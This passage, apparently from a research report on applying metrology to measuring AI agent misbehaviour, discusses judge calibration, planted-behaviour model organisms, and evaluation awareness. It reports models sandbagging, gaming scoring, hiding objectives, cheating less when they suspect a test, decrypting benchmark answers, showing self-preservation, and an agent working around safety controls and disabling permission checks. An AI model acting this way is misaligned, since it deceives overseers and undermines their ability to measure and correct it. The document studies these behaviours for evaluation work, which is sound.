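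Testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once at temperature zero. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a higher temperature, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Part of that increase could come from errors by the judge that labeled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. When the behavior is very rare, people therefore have to read the answers the judge flags.

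The probability of a harmful answer also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama, it went from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

### Scenarios unlike the ones in the test

Every interval so far applies only to the scenarios in the test and others like them. If all 200 scenarios involve repairing small Python programs, the intervals don't cover an agent that manages a company's live database. Messing calls this coverage error, a term from survey research, and gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech. Such a test can give very precise results and still miss much of the toxicity. A larger sample from the same source doesn't help, and neither does a better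 judge. The intervals also assume that an agent behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested.

Metrologists state the uncertainty of any measurement only for a defined measurand. The uncertainty of a hardness number, for example, covers the hardness and not how long a bearing will last. Metrologists can give this answer to skeptics who might call the stated uncertainty of a rate of abnormal behavior an illusion. According to JCGM, definitional uncertainty sets a practical minimum for the total uncertainty.

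Long before it tested AI, NIST had a rule for quantities defined by the method used to measure them. Their uncertainty depends on repeatability, reproducibility, and how well the laboratory believes it has carried out the method. The report must identify the method, and the quantity's name should show that it depends on one, for example by including the word "conventional". The laboratory would then report a "conventional rate of out-of-scope actions under protocol P" rather than the rate at which the agent misbehaves.

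The reply correctly answers the complaint that an interval is dishonest because it doesn't cover everything, but it is less help to a hospital or bank that wants to know what the agent will do on its own computers. The buyer could draw 200 tasks at random from last month's work and have the laboratory run the agent on copies of them. Miller's super-population would then be a real list of tasks. The interval would apply to all of last month's work, including the tasks not drawn, but would apply to next month's only if the work stayed the same.

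## Tracing results to a common reference

In the uncertainty budget for the coding agent, the laboratory corrected its judge model with 600 transcripts that people had classified. A second laboratory might hire other reviewers to classify its own 600 transcripts. If the two groups of reviewers use different thresholds for abnormal behavior, the laboratories will report different rates for the same agent, even if both calculate correctly. Metrologists prevent this with traceability, the documented chain of calibrations from a result to a reference. Two laboratories can compare their results if both chains end at the same reference.

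A record of how someone got a result doesn't trace it to a common reference. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) treats the ability to see which data and steps produced a recommendation as the counterpart of metrological traceability. But JCGM's vocabulary entry *metrological traceability* warns in a note that "traceability" can also mean the history of a sample or document. A complete log of an agent's actions is a history in this sense, and it can't show whether the judge that read it applied the rule correctly.

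### What could stand at the top of the chain

JCGM lets a traceability chain end at a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard, such as a reference material. Abnormality has no unit. A laboratory could claim that its count of out-of-scope actions is traceable to the number one, but Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, call such claims trivial. In their example, a technician finds 63 neutrophils, give or take 8, among 100 white blood cells. The technician needs a standard for recognizing neutrophils. Because neutrophils vary, that standard might be a diverse collection of images with descriptions of the identifying features. By the same reasoning, a count of out-of-scope actions could be traceable to a diverse collection of examples that programmers accept as out of scope.

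The common reference could also be a procedure. A panel of programmers could read each transcript in full, apply protocol P's rule and vote. This would be too slow for thousands of transcripts, which is why laboratories use judge models. According to *Commutability study on three CRMs* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025), the most accurate procedures in clinical chemistry are also often too slow for daily use, so hospitals rely on faster ones. Chemists use the slow procedure to assign a value to a reference material, and each hospital measures that material with the fast procedure to check for errors.

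AI laboratories would probably need the same arrangement, with the panel at the top and a reference material below it. NIST expects a certified material to be stable and homogeneous, meaning that any sufficiently large sample has the same value. The value must be accurate and traceable, and the certificate has an expiry date.

### A frozen model

One candidate is an open-weight model that nobody changes. A standards body could publish the weights with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and would almost certainly change if anyone altered the weights. The body could also supply the exact software that runs the model. Unlike steel blocks, the laboratories' copies would be identical and would not wear out. Their behavior could still vary slightly with the chip and batch size, so the certificate would have to specify the hardware or include this variation in its uncertainty.

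To assign a value, several laboratories could run the frozen agent under protocol P and have the panel read the transcripts. Suppose they agree on a rate of 2.5 percent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 points. A new laboratory then runs the same agent on the same tasks and gets 4.0 percent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.4 points. The difference of 1.5 points is more than three times the combined uncertainty of 0.45 points (√(0.2² + 0.4²)), so the laboratory should look for a fault in its software or its judge. A check like this could have alerted the Singaporean team to its errors on GSM8K without showing it the other institutes' results.

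A hosted model can't serve as the common reference, because its owner may withdraw it. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) compared six judge models in *RH-Detect*, and one, Grok 4.1 Fast, disappeared from the API before they had finished. An open model lasts longer but gradually becomes less useful, because newer agents take on longer jobs with different tools. A laboratory that measures the frozen agent correctly may still misjudge the newer ones.

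### Transcripts with known labels

A set of labeled transcripts can be used to check only the judge, but the transcripts can come from many agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built such a set because it had no ground truth for testing its own monitors. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The behaviors include cheating on a task and deliberately underperforming. METR found natural examples by looking for suspicious scores and keywords, and produced others by instructing a model to misbehave. It then had another model delete any mention of those instructions from the recorded reasoning.

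People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained a listed behavior. METR had prompted the behavior in 1,505 of those 1,676, so it arose naturally in only about a tenth of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 transcripts are benign, but estimates that 6 percent of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, almost three times the number of confirmed natural examples.

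An error rate of 6 percent may be acceptable for training a monitor but is far too high for calibrating a judge of rare behavior. In the earlier budget, the judge flagged 2.0 percent of the agent's transcripts and 1 percent of the ordinary reference transcripts, for a corrected rate of 1.3 percent. Suppose that one in every 100 "ordinary" reference transcripts contained an out-of-scope action. The judge, with its sensitivity of 0.80, would correctly flag most of these, but the laboratory would count them as false alarms. The judge's real false-alarm rate would be about 0.2 percent, and the agent's true rate about 2.3 percent. One wrong label in 100 would have caused the laboratory to miss over 40 percent of the agent's abnormal behavior.

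The reviewers could leave out every doubtful case. NIST did something similar when it certified a reference material made from the ginkgo tree. It rated its confidence in the plant's identity on a scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident" and, according to Possolo and colleagues, certifies an identity only at the highest level. For transcripts, this would exclude cases like the library upgrade, on which judges are most likely to go wrong, so a judge would seem more accurate on the reference set than in real work. A committee could instead keep the doubtful cases and publish a probability for each label.

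Researchers already calibrate judges against human labels, though often only for a single study. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a GLM-5 judge had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. F1 combines the share of bad cases that the judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A judge could get about this score by missing 35 percent of bad cases and raising no false alarms, or by finding every bad case but being wrong about 35 percent of its flags. A laboratory therefore can't use F1 alone to correct a measured rate for the judge's errors, because it needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

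The transcripts never change, but their labels may have to if the committee rewrites its rule on upgrades. The collection also becomes less representative as new models appear.

### Models with a planted behavior

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the ground truth is often unknown for natural misbehavior. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular fault and call them "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. A chemist does much the same by adding a known amount of lead to a blood sample.

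In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the scoring of its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In a similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access, without a view of a model's internal workings, was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Such exercises are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't investigate the same model again.

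Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or writing code that only passes the tests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each.

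The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating in every test, and in most tests it also had an extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model decided whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior (%) |
|---|---|
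| None | 35.5 |
| Completing ordinary text outside the chat format, automated | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2 |
| Continuing an answer that the tester has begun, automated | 51.6 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

For the three automated tools, another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat. The averages also combine very different results across models. Automated text completion found the behavior in 87 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and the models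 used to test it.

As reference materials, these models are as stable and uniform as any frozen model, but their assigned values are weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model 50 scenarios meant to bring out its behavior, and had a language model score the answers. For a behavior that appears in half of the scenarios, the standard uncertainty is 7 percentage points even if every answer is scored correctly. A laboratory also can't use a value assigned by a judge model as independent evidence of whether judge models are right.

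Sheshadri and colleagues also left the base model's existing quirks in place, so an investigator may report a real fault that nobody planted. Chemists handle a similar problem by measuring a blank, a sample without the added substance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five models with planted faults, each paired with a blank. One model stops partway through a list of tasks, but only when its standing instructions suggest that oversight is low. Its blank was trained on the same prompts with well-behaved answers.

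Researchers can even dilute a planted behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, average the weights of a planted model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

The behavior is at full strength at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. A standards body could make a series of models with different values of q, as chemists prepare samples at several concentrations. The behavior might not weaken in proportion to q, so someone would have to measure separately how often each model shows it.

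### Whether a reference material behaves like a real sample

A reference material can make results worse even if its value is accurate. To make blood last, a manufacturer may break open its cells, add chemicals and freeze-dry it. An instrument may then respond differently to this material than to fresh blood with the same lead content. Clinical chemists call a material commutable if it produces the same response as patients' samples containing the same amount of the substance. Linsinger and colleagues stress that commutability is a property of a material and a pair of measurement procedures, so a material can be commutable for one instrument but not for another.

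Judge models could have the same problem. Suppose an agent goes outside its instructions in 2.0 percent of tasks, and two laboratories use judges that never raise false alarms. Judge A finds 60 percent of natural cases and judge B finds 70 percent, so the laboratories measure uncorrected rates of 1.2 and 1.4 percent. Both then calibrate on planted cases, which are more blatant. Judge A finds 95 percent of these and judge B still finds 70 percent. The corrected rates are 1.2 / 0.95, or about 1.3 percent, and 1.4 / 0.70, or 2.0 percent, so calibration has more than tripled the gap between the laboratories.

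This happens with real medical materials. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* reports tests of three kinds of material on five blood-sugar instruments. Whole-blood samples made by the researchers were commutable on three or four of the five, depending on the glucose level. Commercial control materials and pooled serum were not commutable on any of them.

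Quan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked AI judges to detect cheating in six collections of transcripts. The four strongest judges that completed the test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of long tasks with tools, than on the other four collections. GPT-5 Nano was the least accurate judge on those four, at 74 percent, but the most accurate on MALT and TRACE, at 83 percent. Part of this reversal comes from the cut-off for flagging a transcript, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was still better than GPT-5 Nano at ranking suspicious transcripts above innocent ones. The collections also differ in length, subject and labeling, so nobody can attribute the gap to a single cause. But a laboratory that chose or calibrated its judge on the short examples could be badly wrong about a coding agent.

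Training a judge on the reference material can make this worse. Quan and colleagues trained a small judge on free-text examples and measured how often it correctly ranked a good answer above a bad one. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on new examples from the same collections, but only 44.5 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in *DA-RAC* that a judge's scores also varied systematically with how closely the labeled examples in its instructions resembled the case at hand.

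### How natural planted behaviors are

There is good evidence that planting a behavior in a model leaves traces that a natural fault might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers can tell what a model's extra training was about by comparing its internal activity with the original model's. An auditor who relied on such traces would do well on models with planted behaviors but might miss a fault that had developed gradually in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models too easy to audit.

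Planting a behavior can also damage a model, which may make the behavior harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had been given harmless quirks by several methods. Two of the models showed their quirk about 71 percent of the time, but one could hold an ordinary conversation while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed more about the quirk in the model that could converse. Across all 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

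Better training can prevent much of this damage. Wang and colleagues took 80 models that had learned a hidden rule by imitating examples, and retrained each from the same starting point using pairs of better and worse answers. The original planted models' conversation was 86 percent as good as the unmodified model's. Their reasoning scored only 47 percent on a scale where 100 percent means a judge can't tell it from the unmodified model's. Retraining significantly improved both. So a committee could set minimum scores for naturalness and reject planted models that fall short.

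These scores measure resemblance to the model before anyone planted anything. They can't measure resemblance to a model that learned to cheat by itself, since that model may also differ from its earlier version. For that comparison, researchers need natural cases, just as chemists need real patients' blood. Linsinger and colleagues measured their three materials alongside 42 clinical samples, some with added metals. They called a material commutable only if its bias differed from that of the clinical samples by less than a set limit, even after allowing for uncertainty. Most of the results were inconclusive, even with 42 samples.

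The same test for transcripts would compare a judge's sensitivity on natural and planted cases. MALT has 103 natural examples of cheating. If a judge finds 85 percent of them, the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 7 points. With a limit of 5 points, the test could show that planted cases are unsuitable but not that they are suitable. More natural cases could come from everyday use. An online study, *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public collection. At a rate of 1 percent, these would contain 86 cases. To learn what the judge had missed, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as well as those it flagged.

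When a behavior is rare, false alarms matter more than misses, so the test would also have to compare the judge's specificity on the reference set and on the new agent's ordinary work. Planted models don't help with this, but ordinary transcripts are easy to collect.

### The chain for the coding agent

The full chain would begin with the panel and end with a reported rate.

| Link | Work required | State today |
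|---|---|---|
| Reference procedure | A panel reads transcripts in full and applies protocol P's rule | Feasible, once a committee settles the rule |
| Reference set | The panel labels a varied collection and states how sure it is of each label | Partial: MALT has 2,690 reviewed transcripts, mostly prompted or benign |
| Commutability | The panel and several judges classify natural transcripts and the reference set, and researchers compare the judges' errors | Missing for the collections described here |
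| Calibrated judge | The laboratory measures its judge's sensitivity and specificity on the reference set | Feasible |
| Checked installation | The laboratory runs a frozen agent and compares its rate with the certified one | Feasible, once someone certifies a rate |
| Reported rate | The laboratory runs the new agent, corrects the judge's count and combines the uncertainties | Feasible |

Without evidence of commutability, the laboratory knows its judge's error rate on the reference set but not on the new agent. Running the agent more times or using a more careful panel can't supply the missing rate.

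A laboratory can partly avoid the problem by starting from people's classifications of a sample of the new agent's own transcripts, as the method that did best in Fiedler's tests does. In an example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a student labels only 15 answers from each of two versions of a program. If an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks, 15 transcripts would usually contain no bad cases, so the sample would have to be much larger or focus on the transcripts that the judge flagged.

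This method ties the judge to the laboratory's reviewers, who may still disagree with reviewers elsewhere. The laboratory could then use the reference set to test its reviewers instead of the judge. Reviewers who read a transcript in full might handle an unfamiliar agent's style better than a judge model does, though someone would have to check that too.

In any of these arrangements, the laboratory would have to record which version of the reference it used and, as JCGM requires, when it used it. Clinical chemists check whether a new batch of a material behaves like the old one, and *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on how to do so. If leading developers keep to the six-month release cycle Taylor describes, a body that updated its transcripts with every generation of models would have to repeat that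 check about twice a year.

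## Whether models behave the same way when tested

A certified steel block is as hard in a factory as in a laboratory. The chain of calibrations for the coding agent similarly assumes that the agent goes outside its instructions about as often under protocol P as it would on the same tasks at a customer's company. This assumption may be false, because language models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

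### How well models can spot a test

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in the transcripts of agents than in chats, which is a problem for testing coding agents.

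A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of unprompted recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the activity pointed in that direction. At the best layer of each model, the score separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7.

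Real chats and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's written answers, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. A laboratory that counts only the transcripts in which an agent mentions a test will therefore probably undercount test awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its own count of such remarks as a lower bound for this reason.

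Developers now report on models' awareness of being tested in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that the company had seen "only modest behavioral effects". For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used a different measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice.

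Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a writer who posts as cheema. The writer complains that the card gives little or no idea of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A reader who knows that awareness affected choices in 43 percent of transcripts still can't tell whether the measured rate of misbehavior is too low, too high or about right.

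Some testers have withheld results. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model had so often recognized them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a leading model for the same reason. Withholding a number that the test can't support is good measurement practice, but it leaves buyers without a result to use.

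### What happens when researchers change the belief

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts a measurement only if the model then behaves differently. Researchers can check this by "steering" the model, which means adding to or subtracting from its internal activity along a direction associated with being tested.

Steering models against awareness of being tested has usually had small effects. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that it led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehavior by that model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

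*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B toward and away from awareness that it was being tested. Inducing this awareness cut the model's rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, while suppressing it left the rate nearly unchanged. Before steering, only 0.8 percent of the model's answers contained words associated with awareness, so it apparently seldom suspected a test, and there may have been very little awareness to suppress.

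However, steering is imprecise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the direction representing being tested may overlap with the directions that control refusal. If so, steering could change how often a model refuses without changing whether it suspects a test.

Telling the model in words that it is being tested avoids this objection. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice put two Claude models in a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the researcher added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2 and from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1.

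The experiment took a couple of days and used one scenario, and peralice calls it "very tentative". But a fall of 27 points is large, and it makes a low score hard to interpret. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on the researcher's honeypots, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, yet it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

Other studies have found smaller differences. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work on 25 models in which only five changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than 1 percent depending on whether they judged they were being observed. The results vary with the model and the behavior, so a laboratory can't apply one model's correction to another.

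Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models' remarks about being tested for ability from their remarks about being tested for safety. It reports that remarks about ability predict compliance with requests from a safety test. In the break-ins described earlier, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as part of an exercise.

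### A condition that belongs in the definition

Evaluation awareness is like the temperature of a rod whose length is being measured. A warm rod really is longer, so its temperature is part of the definition of the quantity being measured, and engineers state lengths at 20 degrees Celsius. Metrologists distinguish this from the effect of a warm micrometer, which gives a wrong reading of the rod's length. Similarly, if an agent cheats less when it suspects a test, a laboratory that records less cheating has made no error, but it has measured the agent under a condition that is absent when the customer uses the agent.

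Suppose that a coding agent goes outside its instructions in a share r₀ of tasks when it suspects nothing and r₁ when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in a share a of the laboratory's tasks. The laboratory will measure

rate = (1 − a) × r₀ + a × r₁

Suppose an agent behaves abnormally in 2.5 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test (r₀) and in 0.5 percent when it does (r₁). If the old version suspects a test in 30 percent of the laboratory's tasks, the laboratory will measure a rate of 1.9 percent. If a new version with the same r₀ and r₁ suspects a test in 80 percent of them, the laboratory will measure 0.9 percent. The new version appears to have improved by one percentage point, but customers whose tasks arouse no suspicion will see a rate of 2.5 percent from both versions.

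An engineer can correct the measured length of a warm steel rod using its temperature and the known expansion rate of steel. To make a similar correction for an agent, the laboratory would need a, r₀ and r₁. It can estimate r₁ by telling the agent about the test. Estimating r₀ is harder, because the agent may not believe that its work is real even when told so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a particular marker when its prompt looked like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The exact wording matters because a model can be both deployed and under test.

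Makers of length standards partly avoided the problem by using Invar, an alloy that hardly expands when it warms. The equivalent for AI would be a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave this way. A laboratory could check for it by running protocol P with and without a line that announces the test, and reporting the difference in results. A small difference would not be reassuring if the agent had suspected a test in most of the runs without the line.

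### Training towards the test

A developer can also spoil a test by training the model on similar cases, even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this as an experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test consisted of three honeypots in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

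When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases like those in the test, its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they replaced the training answers with ones that reasoned more openly about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much training text. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit. They call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it.

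The researchers also tried a dataset that looked quite different from the test, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. After training on 3 million tokens of this material, the model did as well on the honeypots as the one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and better on an older version of the audit. Two versions of a model could therefore have almost the same score under protocol P, and the score alone couldn't show which had improved generally and which had learned what to do in test-like scenarios.

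The same thing happened with a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on the artificial honeypots, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

This evidence comes from one developer's models and one family of tests, but it is directly relevant to a contract between a buyer and a seller. If the contract names 200 published scenarios, the seller has a strong reason to train on similar ones. Doing so may not be dishonest, since a company that finds its agent deleting tests ought to train it to stop.

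A model can also find the answers to a published test while taking it. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, where its answers have appeared in papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

### Keeping the test secret

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions from developers. In July 2026, NIST started a program that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its overview and road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant, both voluntary. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a task that uses it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST runs in a closed environment and scores with the same metrics as every other model. NIST then publishes the scores and their uncertainties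 on a leaderboard.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests of models' ability to analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. It had results from only one model at the start, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. A secret collection of scenarios for counting out-of-scope actions would need the same closed environment as AITE, plus a judge, a rule and a set of tools for the agent.

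The government plans more secrecy for tests of hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also calls for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to these models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026, as the deadline for both the benchmarking process and the framework, but the framework was still not public in September.

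Classifying tests makes more sense for hacking than for most behavior, since a detailed test could teach attackers something. However, a developer who disagrees with a classified result may have no way to check it. Another laboratory with security clearance could in principle repeat the test, but the public would have to trust that the results agreed. That trust might be misplaced, since the institutes found Singapore's errors on GSM8K only after sharing their code and answers.

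Developers can also train for a secret test without seeing its scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the score on a test by training only on other scenarios with a similar structure. A developer who knows that a secret test contains honeypots about blackmail can do the same. To prevent this, the tester would have to hide the type of scenario as well as the text, and then buyers wouldn't know what the result meant.

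A leaderboard also reveals information that lets developers pick a version that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and each measured rate has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.6 points. The best of the 20 results will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.1 points, better than the true rate. The developer can advertise that version without having seen any of the questions. Limiting submissions would help, as would retesting the winner on new scenarios.

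If the tester queries a hosted model over the internet, the developer's servers receive every question. NIST avoids this by having developers submit their models, but a company with a valuable model may be unwilling to do that.

None of these precautions prevents evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize an artificial situation it has never seen before, just as a person can usually recognize an exam.

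### A published procedure with fresh scenarios

A committee could publish protocol P in full, including the rule, the judge, the settings and the method for writing scenarios, and keep only the current scenarios secret. After each round of tests it would release the old scenarios and write new ones, as many exam boards do with their papers. Outsiders could then repeat the measurements from past rounds and look for mistakes, but they couldn't repeat the current round's until its scenarios were released.

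Parts of this already exist. AITE publishes its evaluation plan and withholds its data. Organizations that follow NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework could also keep their test items private. ANSI reports that comments on the draft were due by October 6, 2026.

The main difficulty is that a new set of scenarios may be harder or easier than the old one. In the earlier example of 200 scenarios, the rate had an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points. If the laboratory writes 200 new scenarios next year, the interval for the change in the rate will be about plus or minus 1.7 points. The laboratory can narrow that interval by also running last year's version of the agent on the new scenarios, if the developer still offers that version. The frozen reference agent can at least show whether the new set is harder.

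A gap between an agent's scores on the released and fresh scenarios is also evidence of training towards the test. Suppose the frozen agent has a rate of 2.5 percent on both sets, and a new commercial agent has 0.5 percent on the released set and 2.5 percent on the fresh one. The sets are about equally hard for the frozen agent, so the commercial agent's low score on the released set probably reflects training on those scenarios or very similar ones. The gap of 2 points is only slightly larger than the interval of 1.7, so a committee would want more than 200 scenarios before accusing anyone. Training on the general type of scenario would lower both scores and leave no gap. To detect that, the committee would need a separate audit with different kinds of situations, as Kutasov and colleagues had.

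The committee could also measure how artificial its scenarios look. It could mix them with real tasks, ask several models to tell the two apart, and reject a set of scenarios if the AUC was too far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The models' answers would miss some cases in which a model recognizes a test without saying so, and the laboratory can examine internal activity only if it has the weights. Even so, an AUC of 0.95 would be a good reason to distrust a low rate of abnormal behavior.

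### Test results and real work

Records of an agent's real work largely avoid the problem that it may behave differently in a test, and they include tasks that no test writer would have thought of. Anthropic publishes some evidence from both tests and real work. On its automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall. The model's *System Card* (2026) also reports that Anthropic monitored its use inside the company and caught it working around safety controls and, very rarely, launching other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

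That figure is far lower than the 33 percent of simulated hacking runs in which the same model did something like plant a malicious package, but the two rates have different denominators and cover different behavior, and the simulation was designed to provoke it. If a completion is one action and a task takes 40 actions, 0.01 percent of completions could be as much as 0.4 percent of tasks. The monitor's rate also includes only the behavior it detects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

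Measuring models on real work also has disadvantages. Customers ask for different things, so two companies' rates aren't comparable. The records are often confidential, so the results are as hard for outsiders to reproduce as those of a secret test. Reviewers also may not know what the programmer wanted.

Records of real work are most useful for checking a rate that a laboratory has already measured. Suppose an agent has a rate of 2.5 percent under protocol P, but reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen tasks from a customer's records and find out-of-scope actions in 100 of them, or 5 percent. The customer's tasks may be more likely to prompt such actions, or the agent may have behaved better in the laboratory because it detected signs of a test. The laboratory could distinguish these explanations by running the agent again on copies of the 2,000 tasks. If the rate stays near 5 percent, the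 laboratory's original scenarios were too easy. If it falls to 2.5 percent, the tasks can't explain the difference, and the laboratory should look for what in its setup made the agent behave better.

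## What a credible standard could specify

A standards committee could already write down most of what a laboratory needs to measure a coding agent's rate of out-of-scope actions. The result would be a documentary standard, which is a written test method rather than a physical reference like a steel block. In it, "shall" would mark what a laboratory must do to claim it followed the method. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains that the word has no regulatory force in a voluntary standard. This paper is one of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts that the agency gives to the private American committee on AI standards, which can propose them to the international committee. A NIST draft on abnormal behavior could take the same route.

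### Ten draft clauses

| Clause | Draft text | Status |
|---|---|---|
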